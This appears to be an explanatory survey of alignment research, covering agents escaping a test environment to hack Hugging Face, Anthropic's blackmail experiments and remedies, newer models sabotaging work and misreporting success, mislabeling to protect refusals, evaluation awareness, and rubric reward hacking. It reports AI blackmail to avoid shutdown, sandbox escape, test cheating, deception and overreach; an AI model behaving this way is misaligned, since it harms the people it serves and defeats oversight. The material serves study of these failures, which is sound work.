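In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was the agents' attempt to cheat by looking up solutions. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training had reinforced this. Agents that should have worked separately also exchanged messages. OpenAI believes this began as a generalisation from training in which agents worked together. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that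 OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The explanation of how the behaviour arose in training therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's analysis.

OpenAI then shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the predecessor as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. However, Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6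 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Neither case isolates the effect of RLHF. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research and ran with reduced safeguards. The cheating that OpenAI traced to training arose on tasks the agents had to complete, not from people's preferences between chat answers. The public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra do not identify which part of its training was responsible. The incidents also do not establish the persona account, since an agent rewarded for cheating may keep cheating without any change of character. They do show that current training methods, including RLHF, have not reliably kept highly capable agents within their instructions once those agents have tools and a difficult task.

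## How Anthropic reduced blackmail in tests of AI agents

In 2025, Anthropic found a related failure when it put models in fictional situations where they could use tools as well as chat. In the best-known test, the model handles a company's email while pursuing an assigned goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Models from other companies sometimes did the same. Researchers use the term agentic misalignment for cases like this, where a model acting with tools pursues an aim against the wishes of the people it works for.

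Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on this test. A longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), describes the experiments behind the change. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training was RLHF on ordinary chat, without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it did not reliably generalise to models that could act. Anthropic found the problem partly because it had begun to look for it. The Claude 4 *System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment.

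### Why the model chose blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded this sort of behaviour during alignment training. Training for other skills might have had harmful side effects, as training on insecure code did in the experiments by Betley and colleagues. Or alignment training might have covered too few situations, so that in an unfamiliar one the model relied on what it had learned in pre-training. They think this lack of coverage was largely responsible. On this view, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does, with an AI that fights to survive.

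One piece of evidence comes from a similar test, in which the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude. Alignment training had apparently taught the model more about how Claude behaves than about how AIs in general should behave. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so slipping into another character cannot be the whole explanation.

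The researchers also ran a small version of Anthropic's alignment training on a Haiku-class model, the smallest kind of Claude. The misalignment rate fell slightly and soon levelled off. If the rewards had encouraged blackmail, the rate should have risen, so the fall is fairly good evidence that they did not. It is weaker evidence against side effects from training on other skills, because the run concentrated on alignment data. The remedies the researchers tried next all fill the supposed gap in some way. Their success supports the explanation without proving it, because a remedy can work even if the problem had a different cause.

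### Examples close to the test

Anthropic's researchers tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on situations very like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI's work. The researchers collected responses, kept about 10,000 in which the AI did not take the unethical option, and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The average misalignment rate across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

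Using the reward model from RLHF to select the examples worked even worse, although reward models had worked well on news articles and harder mathematics. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this one, like the Claude model it was meant to correct, was poor at recognising good behaviour in this setting.

The researchers then changed the content of the responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, when generating them. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed these instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. Training on these responses reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%, and expanding the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens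 reduced it to about 1%.

The AI refused to misbehave in both sets of examples, but it explained its refusals more fully in those written with the extra instructions. In one response written without them, an AI that assesses damaged ships discusses its goals at length and rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences. In one written with them, an AI considers altering performance records. It explains why that would be dishonest, agrees that the measure of its performance is unfair, and looks for a proper way to object. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons for an action than from the action alone. These reasons appeared in the visible answer, because they had switched off the model's separate reasoning step. The difference was similar when they cut every dataset to 8,000 examples, so the amount of data does not explain it.

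### Advice on other people's dilemmas

If a model is trained on near-copies of a test, it is hard to tell whether its good behaviour extends beyond that test. The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid complains that attacks move faster than staff can approve a response. Current rules require approval for any measure that might affect more than 10% of the network, because an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number. It suggests faster approvals, with automatic action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and says the operations team and company leaders should take part in the decision.

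Just 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples close to the test.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
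| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To write the advice data, Claude drafted a user's request, improved it and drafted an answer. It then rewrote the answer after being shown the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think, behave and weigh competing goals. Without the step of improving the request, the misalignment rate rose to only 2%, within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training.

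Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on the quality of the answers, and a different kind of situation was not enough by itself. This fits the claim that reasons matter, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because rewriting an answer can also change its advice, tone and thoroughness.

### What a blackmail score can miss

Anthropic also has a broader alignment assessment, in which an AI agent tries to make the model misbehave in many situations and another model judges the results. Training that closely resembled the blackmail test did not improve results on an older version of this assessment, but the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

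The CoinRun example suggests why. In the training data close to the test, an AI always faces a similar temptation in a similar story, so the rule "resist the temptation in stories like this" fits the examples as well as "act ethically" does. Only the second rule would help in other situations. The advice data could hardly teach the narrow rule, because the AI in those examples never faces the temptation itself. When a model trained on advice stops blackmailing people, it has probably learned something broader. Kutasov and colleagues add that training near the test is also risky, since it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place.

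This affects how to interpret the progress of Anthropic's released models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that agentic misalignment "went to essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on situations close to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations very different from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model.

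Both accounts can be right, but Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score is weak evidence that it was well aligned in general. Opus 4.5's score is better evidence because Anthropic did not train it on near-copies of the test. Leike also relied on broader automated audits, which he called very imperfect but the best measure available. These audits found Sonnet 4.5 much better aligned than the Claude 4 models from four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 better still. Sonnet 4.5's alignment probably did improve, but by less than the fall from frequent blackmail to almost none would suggest.

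### Documents and stories

If the model falls back on pre-training when alignment training leaves a gap, developers could try to change what it falls back on. To do this, Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had only been pre-trained and trained it further on documents that resembled pre-training text. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed Claude's constitution. Others were fictional stories about AIs that behaved well. The researchers then gave the model a small amount of SFT on ordinary conversations so that it could act as an assistant.

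A large set of such documents, mostly stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, which are averages over three tests of a finished version of Claude Sonnet 4. The 65% is for blackmail alone, in a model with much less alignment training. The rate was still falling when the researchers reached about 350 million tokens of documents, and they expect more text to reduce it further.

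Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. About 12,000 of them showed an AI setting healthy boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm, and narrated its thoughts and feelings. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

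The researchers also tested whether the model had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled its contents better gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed people less often, which suggests that the training affected behaviour too. However, the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text may have improved recall and behaviour separately. Even Opus 4.5 still gave different answers about Claude's beliefs and its own, so the training had not made the model fully identify with Claude.

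RLHF mostly changes how likely the starting model is to do things it can already do, so developers can improve the starting model as well as the judgements used to train it. The improvement can carry over to situations that neither the starting model's training documents nor the judgements describe.

### Unused tools and further reinforcement learning

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after the other training stages, so earlier gains are of little use if they disappear during it. To test whether the gains last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model. One had only ordinary SFT. The others had also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those had better SFT data, focused either on avoiding harm or on questions about Claude's values. The researchers then gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions that were better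 aligned beforehand stayed ahead, both in avoiding misbehaviour and in acting admirably, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

But the reinforcement learning consisted of tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it had the same aim as the earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack partly to this kind of problem.

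In another experiment, the researchers changed the reinforcement learning tasks. The original tasks were chats in which a user made a harmful request or tried to get past the model's safeguards. The researchers kept the user's messages but added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the tasks still looked little like the blackmail test. But including the modified tasks in training made the model improve faster on that test and others like it.

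*Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that the unused tools reduced misalignment substantially, but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have caused the improvement. Still, this is an easy way to vary the training, and the result agrees with the earlier ones on varied CoinRun levels, languages and Sokoban commands.

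This is the closest the experiments come to testing what reinforcement learning contributes. Most of the other experiments used SFT, which is quicker to run and adjust. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects, but they give far less detail about those runs. Their work is strong evidence that alignment training can generalise to unfamiliar situations, but much weaker evidence that RLHF does. Only the original failure is a direct finding about RLHF.

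### New failures in newer models

A model with a perfect score on the blackmail test may still misbehave in ways the test was not designed to catch. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other failures in newer models from six companies. In their simulations, a Gemini model secretly disabled part of an experiment it objected to and reported that the run had succeeded. Some models helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors. In another simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee take a matter outside Anthropic because it believed the company was about to mislead the public about safety.

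Lynch and colleagues also asked models to label whether the AI in a transcript had followed its instructions. In every transcript, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told instead that the wrong label would discourage refusals, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. Developers increasingly use models to judge other models, so the values that lead a model to refuse harmful work could also distort developers' measurements.

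These failures can't be used to estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for troubling behaviour and adjusted their scenarios against particular models until they found it. This also makes comparisons between companies unreliable. In several of the episodes, unlike in the earlier blackmail, the model acted against its instructions for what it took to be ethical reasons. Teaching a model better values might not prevent this unless those values include accepting limits on what it may do about wrongdoing.

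### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This can make tests useless, since a model that behaves well only when tested will look the same as one that always behaves well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

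Counting how often a model mentions being tested is the easiest way to measure its awareness, but the count can fall even as the model gets better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When researchers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

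Removing a model's mentions of a test does not remove the test's effect on its behaviour either. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes models that researchers had trained to use type hints more often in tests than in ordinary work. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about the kind of data it handles. When the researchers suppressed every detected mention of a test in the models' reasoning, the main model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model 65 points more often.

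Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. This is the most direct evidence about blackmail, and it suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But the model still refrained from blackmail in about 93% of runs, so most of the improvement since Claude 4 probably has another cause.

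Leike reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.5. Anthropic found and removed a training dataset that made the model much more likely to recognise tests, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. His best guess was that awareness had some effect but a minor one compared with the progress in alignment, though he did not extend this to other companies' models. The models in *Teaching Claude Why* were also less likely to have recognised the blackmail scenario, because both had finished pre-training before Anthropic published it. Later models may have seen it in pre-training.

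The opposite mistake, taking a real setting for a simulation, can also be dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude models attacked real systems during security evaluations after being wrongly told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic confirms that these models had been through their safety training.

### What Leike and Hubinger conclude

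*Teaching Claude Why* lists Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, among its co-authors. The two agree that current models are fairly well aligned, but they draw different lessons from this.

The first models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, were deceiving people or cheating on tests. In early 2025, Leike wrote an internal memo about this because he feared that more of the same training would make it worse. By January 2026, he thought simple interventions had worked so well that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". He noted that this also meant it would be fairly easy to make a malicious version of Claude.

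In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in late 2025, Hubinger argues that developers have so far met only the easy version of the alignment problem. Blackmail is easy to detect because the models often write out their reasons, fictional scenes are enough to provoke it, and anyone who reads the transcript can see that it is wrong. Developers can therefore measure the behaviour, change the training and check the result, as Kutasov and colleagues did. This process fails if a system's work is too complex for people to judge, or if a misaligned model hides its aims well.

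Hubinger is most concerned about reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Gaining resources and influence and avoiding shutdown all help with such tasks, so training would reward them. A model that developed lasting goals in this way might pretend to be aligned to keep them, and rewards based on results would then not correct it. In early 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%. He gave 10–15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a misaligned character, the category in which he places blackmail. He has since lowered his estimate for pre-training alone causing misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%, but he thinks the danger from long tasks remains largely untested because developers have done little training of that kind.

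The blackmail experiments are evidence that alignment training can generalise beyond its examples. They do not test Hubinger's main concern, because they used small and medium-sized models and behaviour that people could easily recognise as wrong. Leike also regards the alignment of superhuman systems as unsolved, but is counting on AI systems that can do research about as well as humans to help solve it. Hubinger supports that plan, but warns that making such systems trustworthy may itself require solving some of the hard problems, and that a race between companies may leave too little time.

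Others are more confident than either of them. According to Transformer, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he expects current methods to be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. Hubinger would rather have researchers deliberately create misaligned models by training them on long tasks, so they can study misalignment and test remedies before it appears in a model people rely on.

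## OpenAI's training on health conversations and its effects elsewhere

Anthropic's blackmail experiments relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning, so they left open whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations can lead a model to behave well in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They reasoned from emergent misalignment that if training on bad medical advice can make a model behave worse on unrelated tasks, rewarding good behaviour in medical conversations might make it behave better on them.

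### Conversations with written criteria

The researchers chose fifteen traits they considered beneficial, including truthfulness, planning for what could go wrong, applying the same standards to everyone, and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). They also chose twelve domains, such as health, law, engineering and creative writing. A language model then wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one domain, in situations where neither a blanket refusal nor simple obedience would be a good answer.

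In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on a fleet of 620 robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. Changing the brightness requires a firmware update, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. A good answer should favour the lowest-risk option. If it recommends an update, it should limit the update to a few charging robots, set conditions for stopping and reversing it, and state the remaining risk plainly.

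Training on such criteria is called rubric-based reinforcement learning. Another model checks each answer against the written criteria, or rubric, and the result becomes the reward. Nobody compares answers, and no reward model learns from people's choices. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this form of the reward:

reward = (weights of desired features present + weights of undesired features absent) / sum of all weights

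Suppose a user asks whether a medical study that the assistant cited earlier is real, and the assistant cannot verify it. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to retracting the claim, 3 to explaining what evidence exists, and 4 to not inventing a citation. An answer that retracts the claim and invents nothing, but leaves out the other evidence, earns 9/12, or 0.75. An answer that explains the evidence but repeats the claim and invents a second citation earns 3/12, or 0.25. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes ordinary verifiable rewards as a special case of this formula, with a single criterion such as whether a sum is correct.

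OpenAI replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run with these conversations. The baseline model had the same starting point and compute, but trained only on standard data. Extra training therefore cannot explain a difference between the two models.

### Results on 53 other tests

On new conversations of the same kind, which covered seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trained model 0.607. The researchers expected this improvement. The results on 53 other public and internal tests are more informative because those tests differed from the training data in their tasks, subjects and scoring. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved even on a test of deceptive tool use, although the researchers had not explicitly trained it to behave well with tools.

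With 53 tests, two or three differences would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results. After the correction, 30 gains and three regressions remained significant.

However, the correction cannot account for chance in the training itself. Two runs on the same data can produce different models, and Jagadeesh and colleagues report no repeated runs. Their error bars cover only variation among test samples, so a significant result shows that these two models differ, but not that the beneficial traits caused the difference. The trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering test and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions. The researchers take this as evidence that the training did not reduce the model's abilities.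 But there is no obvious reason why rewarding fairness and caution should improve programming, so the runs may also have differed in some other way.

Repeating the experiment would help settle this. OpenAI ran the study on its own models, partly with internal tests. As of early October 2026, no outside group appears to have replicated it or published a detailed criticism.

### Training on health alone

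In the strictest test, the researchers replaced 5% of the standard data with conversations only about health, then tested the model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The model beat the baseline on 17, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. After correction, 14 gains and one regression were significant. The table shows four of these results; higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Test | Baseline | Trained on health conversations | Significant gain? |
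|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting reward hacks in impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in its reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No |

The coding result is the most striking because medical knowledge could hardly explain it. In these tasks, a model can pass the tests only by cheating. But a score of 0.400 is still low, and the improvement may depend on how researchers measure cheating. When Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a separate evaluation of impossible coding tasks, the baseline and the model trained to show beneficial traits both misbehaved in nearly half of the runs.

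The gain on the general misalignment test had a p-value of 0.27, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 27% of the time. The case for a broad improvement therefore depends on the number and variety of the other tests.

The researchers also tried the reverse, leaving all health and science conversations out of the special training data, and the model still improved on health and mental health tests. In a blog post about the work, Jagadeesh and colleagues call the health-only result "initially surprising" and say it partly inspired the study.

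The result is perhaps less surprising because the health conversations covered a narrow subject but rewarded behaviour that applies more widely. Rewarding a model for retracting an unverifiable medical claim trains honesty, which a deception test measures in another setting. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their traits and tests may share underlying behaviours, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. Their results are good evidence that a behaviour can carry over from one subject to another, but weaker evidence that training produces good behaviours it never rewarded.

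The researchers suggest that rewards may entrench a beneficial persona, but others dispute the persona account. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that how far misbehaviour spreads to a new prompt depends on how similar the prompt is to the training data, and that this differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

### The same conversations with a different reward

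The conversations might have improved the model whatever answers the researchers rewarded, because they presented difficult situations. To check, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations from all the domains, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant gain on any of ten alignment, health and mental health tests, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven.

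This is the most important control in the study, because it indicates that the reward caused the effect, not the topic. The result agrees with Anthropic's findings on its advice dataset, where nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers. But the researchers did not repeat the control with health conversations alone. The two rewards may also have differed in specificity, since criteria written for one conversation can give a model more information about its mistakes than a general standard of helpfulness.

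The control is also the part of the study closest to ordinary RLHF, which largely rewards helpfulness. Its failure suggests that more of the usual preference training would not have produced the same gains. This is only indirect evidence, because the standard training data probably rewarded helpfulness already, and the model may have had little left to learn from more of it.

### Refusals and realistic prompts

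A model can improve its score on many alignment tests just by refusing more often. The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%, a difference of only 1.2 percentage points but a relative increase of 80%.

The researchers separated out this effect by comparing the models only on prompts that neither had refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the tests measured traits that the training had rewarded, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06.

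Refusals seem to explain much of the improvement on a test of scheming, where a model covertly works against the people it serves. The misalignment rate fell from 68.0% to 39.4%, yet the gain was only 0.002 when neither model refused. Refusing can be the right response, but a model that refuses does not have to do the task honestly.

The trained model might also have become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used prompts drawn from real use of OpenAI's products, which should be harder to recognise as tests. The trained model did better than the baseline on 14 of them, so recognition is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The artificial tests may exaggerate the improvement, or the baseline may already have handled most everyday requests well, leaving less room to improve.

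### Satisfying the rubric without improving the answer

Written criteria can fail as a training signal if the judge wrongly decides that an answer meets them, or if they leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues studied both problems in small open models trained to answer medical and science questions.

They first looked at criteria that the training judge had only just begun to count as met. A panel of three stronger models checked these judgements. With a weak judge, the share that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% during the medical training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Many of the errors were simple, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

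However, a strong judge could not correct for a poor rubric. The three panel models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving out something undesirable. This imbalance probably encouraged longer answers with more mistakes, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by changing the weights. They also trained only one model for each setting.

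A higher score from the training rubric is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a better check, in which a stronger judge from another model family regrades answers to unfamiliar prompts. OpenAI's 53 tests provide a similar safeguard because they use many different scoring methods. HealthBench, one of the medical tests, is less independent than most because it also scores answers against written criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria rewarding the inclusion of something carried about 76% of the weight. The coding tests are a better check because a model that cheats still fails, even if its answer is longer and has more disclaimers.

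### Harmful prompts and further training

Jagadeesh and colleagues next instructed both models to act as bad medical advisers and measured their average scores on five health and mental health tests. The baseline model's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the model trained on beneficial traits fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions meant to produce disallowed mental health responses had even less effect on the trained model, which scored about 0.423, while the baseline scored 0.184.

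When the prompt encouraged careful medical advice, both models improved by about 0.09, so the trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. This comparison is fairly convincing because both models used the same amount of compute, though all five tests were on subjects covered by the special training data.

The researchers also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, to see whether the models would get worse in other areas too. The table shows how much the score fell on each test.

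| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving medical advice, as intended, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the model trained on beneficial traits. However, the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary. They already had a baseline trained on standard data, and fine-tuning it in the same way would have shown how much the beneficial traits contributed.

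They also warn that methods for making a persona harder to dislodge could make a harmful persona harder for developers to correct.

### Whether alignment tests measure the same thing

The idea of training general traits assumes that different alignment tests partly measure the same underlying behaviour. The researchers checked this by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests. For each pair of tests, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests rank the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

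The average correlation between the tests was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, the average nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the tests have something in common, but not much. The correlation fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for the models' general capabilities. Even two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly with each other.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found much more consistent results across categories than OpenAI did. It tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios, and models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. The models varied widely in quality, which makes a common ranking easier to see, and one model judged all the answers. OpenAI compared fewer models, all from one company, on tests with many different designs.

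In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks about the same concept. They suggest that researchers may be using the same word for different things.

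Some kinds of good behaviour also conflict. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that eight safety benchmarks measured three separate abilities across 134 models. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. A second ability, measured partly by a test of truthfulness, was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refused.

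These weak correlations do not contradict OpenAI's training results. Released models differ in many ways, whereas the experiment measured the effect of changing a small part of the training. A reward can raise several scores at once even if they usually vary independently. But developers cannot assume that a model that scores well on one alignment test will do well on another, so they need a broad set of tests each time they claim broad improvement.

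## The dispute over emergent abilities

Developers can only check alignment training against abilities they know a model has, so it matters whether new abilities appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that they often do. They defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which implies that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models.

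### Chance level, then a steep rise

When an ability is emergent, a model family's score typically stays near chance through several tenfold increases in training compute, then climbs well above it. Chance is 25% on questions with four options and close to zero on sums. The table gives three of the cases Wei and colleagues list and, for each, the smallest model that did clearly better than chance.

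| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The flat part of such a curve can be misleading, as results on the Word in Context benchmark show. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM model later succeeded without the changes they had suggested, mainly because it was larger.

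The sizes in the table are not fixed for each task. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, had failed despite being more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be one reason. They also cite a study in which fine-tuning on instructions helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, whereas InstructGPT followed instructions with 1.3 billion.

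The safety worry about emergent abilities predates the term. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that a model's average loss is predictable while its particular abilities are not. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. They compare this to weather, where a single day varies much more than a seasonal average.

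They argue that this combination is awkward for safety, because predictable loss encourages companies to invest in larger models, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what those models will do. If a dangerous ability followed the same curve as addition, tests on the smaller models would detect almost no sign of it, and developers would have little reason to prepare safeguards before training the largest one.

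### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Their argument starts from the scaling law for loss. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability p that the model gets a token right rises smoothly too, because p = e^(−loss). Exact match, however, counts an answer as right only if every token is right. For an answer of L tokens, and assuming that errors are independent, this gives:

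probability that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

The table shows what happens as p rises. The last column is the average number of wrong tokens in a five-token answer, a score that gives partial credit.

| p | Five-token answer right | Twenty-token answer right | Wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
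| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

As a model's accuracy on single tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its exact-match score on five-token answers rises about nineteenfold, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The effect is stronger for longer answers, so a model could improve for a long time on twenty-token answers before its exact-match score rose noticeably.

The same formula also converts the exact-match scores on addition back into values of p. If each sum had three tokens, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to p values of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. Much of the abruptness disappears, although going from 0.43 to 0.93 is still a large improvement for a model 13 times the size.

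Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. For example, one missed carry can make two digits of a sum wrong. When errors cluster, whole answers are right more often than the formula predicts, and the curve is less steep.

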